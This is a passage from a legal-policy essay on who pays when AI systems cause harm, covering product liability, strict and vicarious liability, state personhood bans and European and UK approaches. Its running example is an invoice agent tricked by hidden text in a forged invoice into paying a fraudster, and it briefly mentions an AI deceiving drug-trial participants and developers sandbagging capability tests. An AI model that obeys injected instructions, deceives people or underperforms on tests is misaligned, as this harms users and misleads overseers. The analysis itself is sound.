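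The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned the company that used the chatbot, so it is little help in deciding when a developer should pay.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The law (California Civil Code section 1714.46) leaves every other defense in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

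In the invoice case, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to pay. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the trick, that the bank had set the payment limit too high, or that the bakery had ignored a warning. If a court found the bakery 10 percent at fault, its award would fall from $40,000 to $36,000. The bakery would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability, because AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new claim.

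Utah has a narrower rule. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*, a company there can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by saying the AI did it.

Other state laws address personhood directly. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both. Four have passed, although Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's law only defines "person" and doesn't prohibit AI personhood outright. The table gives the latest reported status of the main measures.

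| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Gives a general definition of "person" | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood | Law since 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
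| Oklahoma | Declares that AI systems are not persons | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Denies AI personhood and bars it from owning property or bearing liability | Sent to a House committee in October 2025; not enacted |

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, brought the Utah challenge on separation-of-powers grounds, as described in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The law firm Orrick summarizes the Tennessee law. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio is unlikely to pass any AI legislation this year, according to Trau (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

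Maynard told SAN that he wanted to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". A ban does serve that purpose. A Utah court couldn't recognize the invoice agent as the defendant in the bakery's lawsuit, however well the agent had done on its exam, unless the legislature changed the law or the challenge succeeded.

The Regulatory Review accepts the concern about liability but objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to revisit the science. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which the ban would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. This seems a sensible compromise, since it would prevent an underfunded AI system from being the defendant today without settling what future systems might deserve.

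A ban still leaves open which human or company should pay. Ohio's bill goes further than most by addressing that question. As Ehrett describes it, the owner or user of an AI system would be responsible for the harm it causes, unless the developer or manufacturer were responsible under product liability principles. The AI system itself could never be liable.

But the bill would also protect the parent companies of businesses that use AI, unless there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing. A bank could therefore run its payment agent through a subsidiary with $5 million. If the agent caused $100 million in losses and the victims had no product liability claim, they would face the same shortfall as if the defendant were an electronic person, even though every defendant was an ordinary company.

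## How product liability judges a capable system

Under Ohio's bill, victims could recover from the developer only through product liability. They would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product can do its job well and still be defective. For example, a chainsaw that fells trees faster than any other is defective if its guard keeps falling off.

### Three kinds of defect

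American courts recognize three kinds of defect, and a victim needs to prove only one. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked soda bottle does. The maker is liable no matter how carefully it inspected the product. Copies of a program are normally identical, so these defects are rare in software. The bakery might have such a claim if a failed update had left its copy of the agent without a safeguard that every other customer received.

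The bakery's lawyer could also argue, more boldly, that the agent departed from its design because the developer intended it to ignore instructions hidden in invoices and it obeyed one. If courts accepted this, nearly every mistake by an AI system would be a manufacturing defect, and liability would be very strict. Courts would more likely treat the trained model as the design, since every copy has the same weakness.

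A product has a design defect if its design makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, like a car whose fuel tank ruptures in minor collisions. It has a warning defect if the maker failed to tell users about a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions would have reduced. A developer that knew about the risk from hidden text could have told the bank to have a human approve every payment to a new account.

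### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A baker would not expect the agent to follow instructions written in invisible text. But most people have no settled expectations about how AI agents read documents, and California's Supreme Court has limited this test to products that users can judge from everyday experience. A high exam score would, if anything, help the bakery under this test, because a developer that advertises its agent as the equal of a human clerk raises what customers can reasonably expect.

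Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Many states also require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have sold at an acceptable cost. For the invoice agent, that design could be the same agent with the $200,000 screen for hidden text, which would prevent $400,000 of fraud a year.

The alternative design has to remain useful, so its side effects count too. If the screen blocks 1,000 genuine invoices a year and each costs $150 to sort out, its full cost is $350,000. That is still less than the fraud it prevents, so an agent without the screen is defective. If it blocks 2,000, the full cost rises to $500,000, which is more than the fraud it prevents, and the developer can reasonably leave it out.

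The clerks' exam is irrelevant to this calculation, which compares the agent as sold with the same agent plus a screen. The developer could reply that its agent is very useful and makes fewer mistakes than human clerks. That would be a good argument against taking the agent off the market, but the bakery only wants it to have a screen.

Abbott expected that in some industries courts might take decades to start judging machines against other machines, but the risk-utility test already lets them. The child hit by the car with the delayed brakes, for example, could compare that car with the same car without the software fault.

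### How strict is strict liability?

The calculation for the screen is almost the same as in Learned Hand's formula, so a developer that omits a worthwhile precaution is negligent and its design is defective. American "strict" liability for design defects is therefore much closer to negligence than its name suggests.

Unlike negligence, product liability doesn't require the victim to find a careless employee, and it can make a retailer liable for a defective design the retailer had no part in. In California, once a victim shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But the bakery would still need an expert and access to the developer's files, and the expense of getting them is what made a negligence claim not worth bringing.

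This makes a threshold like Abbott's less drastic than it sounds. If design claims moved from product liability to negligence, victims would lose less than one might expect, but developers would also gain less from automating. Victims of manufacturing defects would have the most to lose, because liability for those defects doesn't depend on care.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law applies only if the AI system is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service. People harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence.

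*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early departure from the prevailing theory that software is not a product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants relied on the prevailing theory, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). In May 2025, a federal judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed.

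The judge distinguished between the app's design and the ideas expressed in it. Garcia complained about what the chatbot had said to her son, but she also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product as far as her claims concerned design choices like these. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that courts had already reasoned this way about social media platforms. The defendants also argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept that at that stage.

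According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly aim their complaints at guardrails, default settings and marketing, so that the case looks like a dispute about a defective product rather than about content. This approach would suit the invoice agent case well, because the bakery's complaint is about a payment rather than anything the agent said.

The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and helped integrate it. If the invoice agent ran on another company's model, the bakery might also be able to sue that company.

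*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judge assumed the allegations were true and decided only that the case could go ahead. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal, the National Law Review reports. The parties settled before any ruling on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

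In February 2026, California coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI before one court. The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design," its tendency to flatter and agree with users, and allege that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* identifies the model at issue as GPT-4o, which did badly in Jones and Bergen's imitation test. If the allegations are right, a model can seriously harm people who know it is a machine.

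Eight state attorneys general and several more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, a charge that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Developers still dispute whether product liability applies to their systems. In May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for it, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). This argument is stronger when the harm comes from a false statement, because the law has other remedies for that. In July, for example, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over accusations its chatbot had allegedly invented about him (Claims Journal, 2026).

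### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

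A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A developer could offer a test score as one of those circumstances, but no score alone decides whether the product is defective. A victim can't prove a defect merely by showing that a better product exists.

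The directive's biggest change for AI is that makers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale. They can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from an update within their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Suppose an app that recommends insulin doses matches specialists on a medical exam in January. In March the developer sends out an update that makes the app misread one brand of glucose meter, and in April a patient takes ten times the right dose. Because the update caused the defect, the developer couldn't use this defense, and the January exam result would do little to help it.

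The patient would also get help with proof. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

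A tenfold overdose would probably qualify as an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient shows that this is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Developers keep some defenses, including that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. But for a product the maker still controls, the relevant knowledge includes what people learned after the sale. Once researchers publish a new attack, a developer that can still update its agent will struggle to argue that nobody could have known. Developers also can't reduce what they owe by blaming a fraudster who exploited the defect, or by excluding liability in a contract.

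The bakery can't benefit from these rules because the directive doesn't cover its loss. The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes property used only for business. A fraudulent transfer causes a purely financial loss, so even a private customer whose agent emptied her savings account would probably have no claim under the directive. The bakery faces the same obstacle in American courts.

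In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped by making fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for financial losses where national law allows them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability rules from members of the European Parliament, while the Commission's Henna Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers, but those fines don't compensate the bakery for its losses.

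### Two American bills

US Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and expressly refers to harm to businesses as well as consumers. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable on that last ground even if it had taken all possible care.

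The bill still requires victims who allege a defective design to prove that there was a reasonable alternative, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". It ties this requirement to the ground of careless design, so it isn't clear whether a victim who relies on strict liability could avoid it. Avoiding it would make a large difference to the bakery, and Congress should settle the question before passing the bill.

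A less conspicuous provision, under which courts could award winning victims their reasonable legal costs, might matter more to small claimants. For the bakery, with a 50 percent chance of winning and $30,000 in costs, it would raise the claim's expected value from minus $10,000 to $5,000 (0.5 × ($40,000 + $30,000) − $30,000). This assumes that a court accepts the lost payment as a harm covered by the act.

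The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, offered to state legislatures in July 2026. It would classify the most capable AI models as products, even when companies deliver them as a service. Models would not be legal persons, and developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model acted autonomously or possessed "intelligence, understanding, or intent".

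The bill contains a capability threshold, but it works in the opposite direction from the proposals to reduce liability. The bill covers a model if it can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption without meaningful human control. A model built and used only for one narrow task is not covered. This is a more sensible use of capability evidence, because a system that can do more can usually cause more harm. The threshold would still need careful administration, since a developer could have a reason to make its model look less capable in tests to avoid being covered.

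Courts would judge defects under existing state law and would also consider human control, safety measures and testing before release. The safety measures include protection against prompt injection, which is the bakery's problem. However, the bill makes no special provision for purely financial losses, so the bakery could prove the defect and still recover nothing in a state that doesn't compensate such losses.

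### What test results can prove

Tests are much more useful for deciding whether a product was defective than for deciding whether defects should matter. The table shows four results that might appear in the invoice agent's files.

| Test result | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| Hidden text redirects one in 20 test payments | The developer knew about the risk |
| With a screen, the rate falls to one in 500 | A safer design was feasible |
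| The clerks' exam contained no forged invoices | Advertising the score without saying so gave users inadequate warning |
| Experts attack the agent for months and find no way to redirect a payment | The developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen the fraud |

The last result rightly helps the developer. Foreseeability is often a central dispute. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it could have foreseen the attack or that it owed anyone a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

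Tests that compare two versions of a system are especially valuable. Thaman's simple security measures, for example, sharply reduced cheating without making the models less successful. A similar result for the invoice agent would nearly prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, because it would show the benefit of the change and its effect on usefulness.

As under a recklessness rule, a developer has a reason not to run tests that could help its opponents. The EU's presumption for undisclosed evidence only partly solves this, because a developer can't disclose a test it never ran. The Future of Life Institute's bill does better because it would make skipping tests risky too. Courts would consider whether the developer had tested the model adequately, with independent experts and in realistic conditions, and whether it had tested again after major changes. The developer would have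 to keep its records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against it if they were missing.

### Proving a defect in an opaque model

An AI model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and the bakery can't find the faulty ones. It may not need to, because the screen sits outside the model. An expert can show that the agent would have been safer with the screen without explaining why the model followed the hidden text. The AI LEAD Act would also let courts infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That inference would work well for a tenfold insulin dose but less well for a subtle forgery, because even the best feasible agent will sometimes make a mistake.

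Causation is harder, because the safer version might have failed too. An expert could replay the forged invoice many times with and without the safeguard. If the agent pays the fraudster in a share p₀ of runs without it and p₁ with it, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the bakery's loss is roughly

(p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀.

This assumes that the safeguard never causes a fraudulent payment that the agent would otherwise have refused. If the rate falls from 30 percent to 2 percent, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the bakery's loss is 93 percent, and the bakery should win. If the rate falls only to 20 percent, the chance is 33 percent. American courts ordinarily require more than 50 percent, so the bakery would lose, and so would every other victim of the same forgery. The developer would pay nothing, even though the safeguard would have prevented a third of the losses.

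The EU directive would be more favorable to an injured person in this position. Once she proved a defect, the court would presume that it caused any harm typical of such a defect, and the developer would have to produce the replay to rebut the presumption.

A replay also requires the exact version of the system that caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers keep records, including logs and test results, but it doesn't list a copy of the model among them. A legislature that adopts the bill should add one, because developers replace their models so often that a lawsuit can easily outlast several versions.

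## Strict and vicarious liability for developers and deployers

If the bakery can't replay the forged invoice, or can't afford an expert to do it, its product liability claim may fail even if the agent was badly designed. Under the kind of strict liability that applies to dynamite, the bakery would only have to show that the agent caused its loss. Victims prefer this lighter burden of proof. Economists have a separate argument for strict liability, which depends on how often people use a system.

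### How carefully and how often

A motorist can prevent accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Negligence law mostly deals with the first. Motorists who take reasonable care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the danger to pedestrians gives them no financial reason to skip a trip, even a pointless one. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives that the two rules create, and Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the result in a short model. Let x be the cost of reasonable care each time someone does the activity, p the probability of an accident despite that care, and h the harm. Doing the activity once more is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds

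x + p × h.

A strictly liable injurer pays for both the cost of care, x, and the expected harm, and so chooses the right level of activity. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays only x and so engages in too much of the activity.

In a new version of the invoice agent example, fraud costs an average of 10 cents per payment without a screen for hidden text. The screen costs 1 cent per payment and cuts the loss to 4 cents, so the developer would install it under either rule. No reasonable precaution would prevent the remaining 4 cents of harm. The table assumes that customers don't know about this risk. "Value" is what they will pay for the service beyond its running costs.

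| Type of payment | Payments per day | Value of each | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 4 million | 12¢ | 11¢ | 7¢ |
| Small bills | 3 million | 8¢ | 7¢ | 3¢ |
| Extra orders to catch brief discounts | 3 million | 3¢ | 2¢ | −2¢ |

No human clerk would bother with the extra orders, but an agent can place them almost for free. Under a negligence rule, the developer makes $60,000 a day from these orders while customers lose $120,000 to fraud. The developer would stop offering them under strict liability because it would have to pay for those losses.

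If the average loss is $500, an expected loss of 4 cents a payment means that the agent misdirects one payment in 12,500. It would have a 92 percent chance of completing a 1,000-invoice test without a mistake, and would then misdirect 800 payments a day. A statute that moved the developer from strict liability to negligence after the test would let the developer ignore those 800 payments just as it began using the agent on a large scale. If the agent really were almost perfect, the developer would owe very little under strict liability and wouldn't need the lighter standard.

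If customers knew the exact risk, they would turn down an extra order worth 3 cents that exposed them to 4 cents of fraud, so a negligence rule would do no harm in this case. A pedestrian hit by someone else's driverless taxi had no chance to turn down the trip.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court can't check. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm that, under a negligence rule, might keep an old crane because it knows that nobody could easily prove it needed a new one. A developer could also skip six months of safety research, and the bakery would struggle to prove that reasonable care required it.

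Shavell acknowledges that the argument has a limit. Victims can also reduce accidents by doing less of what exposes them to harm, but full compensation gives them no reason to. No rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to the right level of activity. Strict liability is better when the injurer's level of activity matters more than the victims', which seems likely when one developer's decisions affect 10 million payments a day.

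### Dynamite and frontier models

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets two main conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The current version no longer weighs the activity's value to the community, as an earlier one did.

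The bakery would fail the first condition because it lost only money. The second condition is hard for any successful AI system to meet. Shavell explains that an activity can be common because many people do it, as with driving, or because one company does it everywhere, as with gas pipelines. If an agent passed its test and half the country adopted it, a court could refuse to apply strict liability because the agent was so widely used. A victim's lawyer might reply that the relevant activity is training frontier models (the most capable ones), which only a few companies do.

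Shavell would abolish the second condition because common dangers injure the most people. He found no other country that has it. In a 1930 French case, a department store was liable after its delivery truck struck a girl, although nobody could show that the driver had been negligent.

A legislature could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill published in July alongside its product liability bill, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

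- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries would count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Companies that only deploy the model would be exempt from the act, but not from other laws. A developer couldn't use a contract to make them cover its liability.

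Like the institute's other bill, this one uses capability to increase liability. It covers general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a figure the bill leaves open to change) and are capable of causing harm on this scale. That makes sense for disasters, but the bill does nothing for ordinary victims. It would apply only if more than 25,000 bakeries lost $40,000 each and a court counted stolen money as property damage. The threshold is also abrupt. If a model kills 99 people in a year, their families have to rely on existing law, but one more death makes the developer strictly liable for all 100.

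### Weil's case for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability more widely. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he observes that after a crash a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large SUV. He expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, asking whether the developer ran the usual safety tests but not whether it should have released the model at all. He thinks this is a poor standard when nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

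Strict liability can't deter a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is

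0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive another $20 million.

This is a clever way to make a developer pay for a catastrophe before it happens, but $2 billion is the right amount only if such a system is certain to cause a smaller accident first. If only one dangerous system in ten does, a developer that creates a $2 billion risk can expect to pay $200 million, so the award would need to be ten times larger. Weil recognizes that his scheme depends on these smaller accidents being frequent. Punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, but only ten times the maximum if there were 10.

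The law would also have to change. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss, which here would mean 200 times. The jury's estimate of 0.2 percent would be little better than a guess, but Weil reasonably answers that every AI safety policy depends on a similar estimate, and a jury at least sees how the system failed.

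### An employee that isn't a person

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person, so it doesn't cover the acts of an AI agent, even though it looks like the natural rule for an agent doing a clerk's job. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that under English law nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, though an employer can be liable for an employee who uses it carelessly.

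A bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents could therefore escape a form of liability without making anyone safer. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) says that letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies", because it would give them a reason to prefer AI to human workers even when the AI was no better. He thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

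Rhode Island's S0358 shows that a legislature can do something similar without making the AI a person, although the developer would pay instead of the deployer. Courts would judge an AI's act as if a human had done it. If an agent lied to obtain a payment, for example, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind a human would have had. The developer would be liable only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

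The bill also contains something close to a test threshold. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), the House version of S0358, a developer escapes this strict liability by showing that the model "satisfied the standard of care applicable to humans" who perform the same function. If that standard applies to the particular act that hurt someone, the clause adds little, because an act that met it wouldn't have been negligent anyway. A developer could therefore argue that the clause must mean something more, and offer the agent's score on the clerks' exam as proof that it met the standard. The legislature should have written the clause to exclude that reading.

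A successor bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's 2026 *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, makes the problem worse. It would protect users as well as bystanders, which would help the bakery if its lost money counts as an injury. But it would also make the human standard an "absolute defense" against every kind of claim, including claims under existing law. For example, the child hit by the car with the delayed brakes would lose her product liability claim if the developer proved that no careful human could have stopped in time.

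AI Frontiers raises the concern that small developers would struggle with a different liability law in each state. The 2025 bill largely avoided this problem by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of them. The 2026 bill has no such minimum.

Neither bill has become law. S0358 died in June 2025 (BillTrack50, *RI S0358*, 2025), and a House committee recommended further study of its successor in March 2026 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026).

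### When everyone was careful

Accidents also happen when nobody did anything wrong. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes "manufacturer residual liability" for these cases. The operator (here, the deployer) pays for accidents caused by its own carelessness, and careless victims bear their own losses. When both were careful, the manufacturer pays, and the victim wouldn't have to prove a defect.

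| | Victim was careful | Victim was careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator was careful** | Manufacturer pays | Victim bears the loss |
| **Operator was careless** | Operator pays | Operator, victim or both, depending on the negligence rule |

Under this rule, operators and victims have a reason to be careful because they can avoid bearing the loss that way. The manufacturer can't, so it has a reason to invest in safer technology until another dollar of research would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Courts don't have to decide how much research is enough, which they are badly placed to do. The manufacturer would also want the robot to record how people use it, to help prove that an operator was careless.

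The rule doesn't make a careful operator limit its use of the robot. Guerra and colleagues would leave that to the manufacturer, which could charge for each use. In the payment example, the developer would charge 4 cents per payment to cover the remaining harm, so customers would stop placing extra orders worth only 3 cents to them. A competitor whose system caused less harm could charge less.

In the model, sensible operators are always careful, but real operators sometimes aren't. One operator's mistake could then excuse a manufacturer that made a worse one. If the bank carelessly set the payment limit too high, the developer might pay nothing for leaving out a cheap screen. The authors allow ordinary product liability to cover malfunctions, and a legislature should keep it for bad designs too. The authors also exclude fully autonomous robots, whose operators have no control over them.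 For those, the same logic would make the manufacturer pay for every accident the victim didn't carelessly cause.

### The English approach

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on AI liability in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it after consulting experts including Abbott. It covers unintended harms. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) notes that the statement isn't law, although English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

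According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce expects contract and negligence law to settle most cases. It confirms that an AI has no legal personality, which rules out vicarious liability. But some duties are non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes them remains responsible even after giving the work to someone else. A hospital has such a duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI it uses for treatment injures a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if its decision to use the AI was reasonable. For these victims, non-delegable duties largely make up for the absence of vicarious liability.

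Other victims generally have to prove negligence. Slaughter and May report that when a chatbot makes false statements, courts should look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, rather than in the output itself. Professionals could be negligent for using AI badly, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Strict product liability covers death, injury and damage to private property, and it probably applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The new EU directive is much broader and covers software on its own.

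Causation may be hard to prove when a system is opaque. Normally a victim must show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. When several careless parties contributed to a single harm, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court couldn't instead accept proof that one of them contributed materially. A victim's own carelessness would reduce the award, as when someone follows an AI's driving route despite knowing it is hazardous.

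The statement leaves the bakery's case uncertain. The Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer could be liable for foreseeable harm that an AI causes autonomously, but probably not for misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse. When a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, the harm comes partly from misuse and partly from the AI's autonomous action. The bakery's best argument would be that the developer knew about hidden text and should have blocked it.

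Liability for defamation is also unsettled. In its draft, the Taskforce distinguished those who create a defamatory statement from those who pass it on, and doubted that an AI's developer was the creator. In the final version, the question is instead whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication, which depends heavily on the facts.

### Google's own words

The Munich Regional Court was more definite in May 2026, when it considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The first source they cited was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

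German courts had treated search engines as indirectly responsible for what they display, and so liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI overview is Google's own content, because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of its sources. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy, since the cited websites had never made those claims. This approach avoids the problem with vicarious liability, because the court didn't have to find that the AI itself had done anything wrong.

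Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that users' ability to check doesn't excuse a false statement, and that a summary they always had to check would be of little use.

The ruling does not address how accurate the overviews are on average. Schneier reports tests in which they were wrong about 10 percent of the time and calculates that, at 5 trillion searches a year, this amounts to 16,000 wrong overviews every second. The real figure is lower because he assumes that every search produces an overview. But even a small fraction of that figure would be a lot of errors, despite the system being right nine times out of ten.

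The ruling is a preliminary injunction that carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation but awards no damages. Because the publishers had already complained, the court did not decide whether Google would have been responsible before they did. Google said it would appeal, as Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are also moving toward liability, under different laws, and the Hamm case may let Germany's Federal Court of Justice settle the matter.

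### What strict liability would cost

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If developers have to insure the same injuries and pass the premiums on, customers pay for the same coverage twice. If strict liability prevented $3 million of injuries a year but added $5 million in duplicated insurance costs, people would be safer but $2 million a year worse off overall.

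Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, so his objection could influence American courts. It is serious for medical bills but much weaker for the bakery's losses, unless the bakery already has insurance against this kind of fraud. A legislature could also reduce the duplication by letting health insurers reclaim their costs from the developer, though the insurers would spend some of the savings on legal fees.

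A second worry is that strict liability could discourage innovation. Weil argues that it discourages a product only when its risks exceed its benefits, but this is true only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose a research tool earns its developer $20 million, gives everyone else $100 million in benefits, and causes $40 million in harm. A strictly liable developer would withdraw it, and society would lose $80 million in net benefits. Weil proposes subsidizing products that benefit the public. A $25 million grant would keep this tool on the market while the developer still paid for the harm, but officials would have to identify such products and estimate their benefits.

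*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would instead make developers strictly liable up to a cap, as American law does for nuclear power. It argues that above a very high level, more liability reduces activity without making anyone more careful. By Shavell's reasoning, though, less activity is a benefit if the activity isn't worth its risks. Weil adds that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe but don't yet know how to do the same for frontier AI.

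Open-weight models are a harder case for strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make their developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, including harm from modified versions. A developer can't charge for each use of a model that anyone can copy, and can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Strict liability would therefore mainly affect the decision to release the model. That may be right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but extending the rule to everyday harms could end the release of many useful models.

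It can seem unfair to make a developer pay for a crime that someone else commits with its AI, and the Rhode Island bills wouldn't, because they exclude harm that the user intended. But in Weil's view, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape negligence liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards wouldn't stop a determined scammer. The wrongdoer should pay first when someone can find them, but the fraudster who took the bakery's $40,000 has disappeared, so if only the fraudster is liable, the bakery gets nothing.

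## Automated vehicles: who answers once the car drives itself

The bakery struggles to find a defendant partly because nobody decided, before the agent was deployed, who would be responsible for its mistakes. Britain has tried to decide this in advance for self-driving cars. When a car passes the capability test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the human driver has less responsibility and a company has more.

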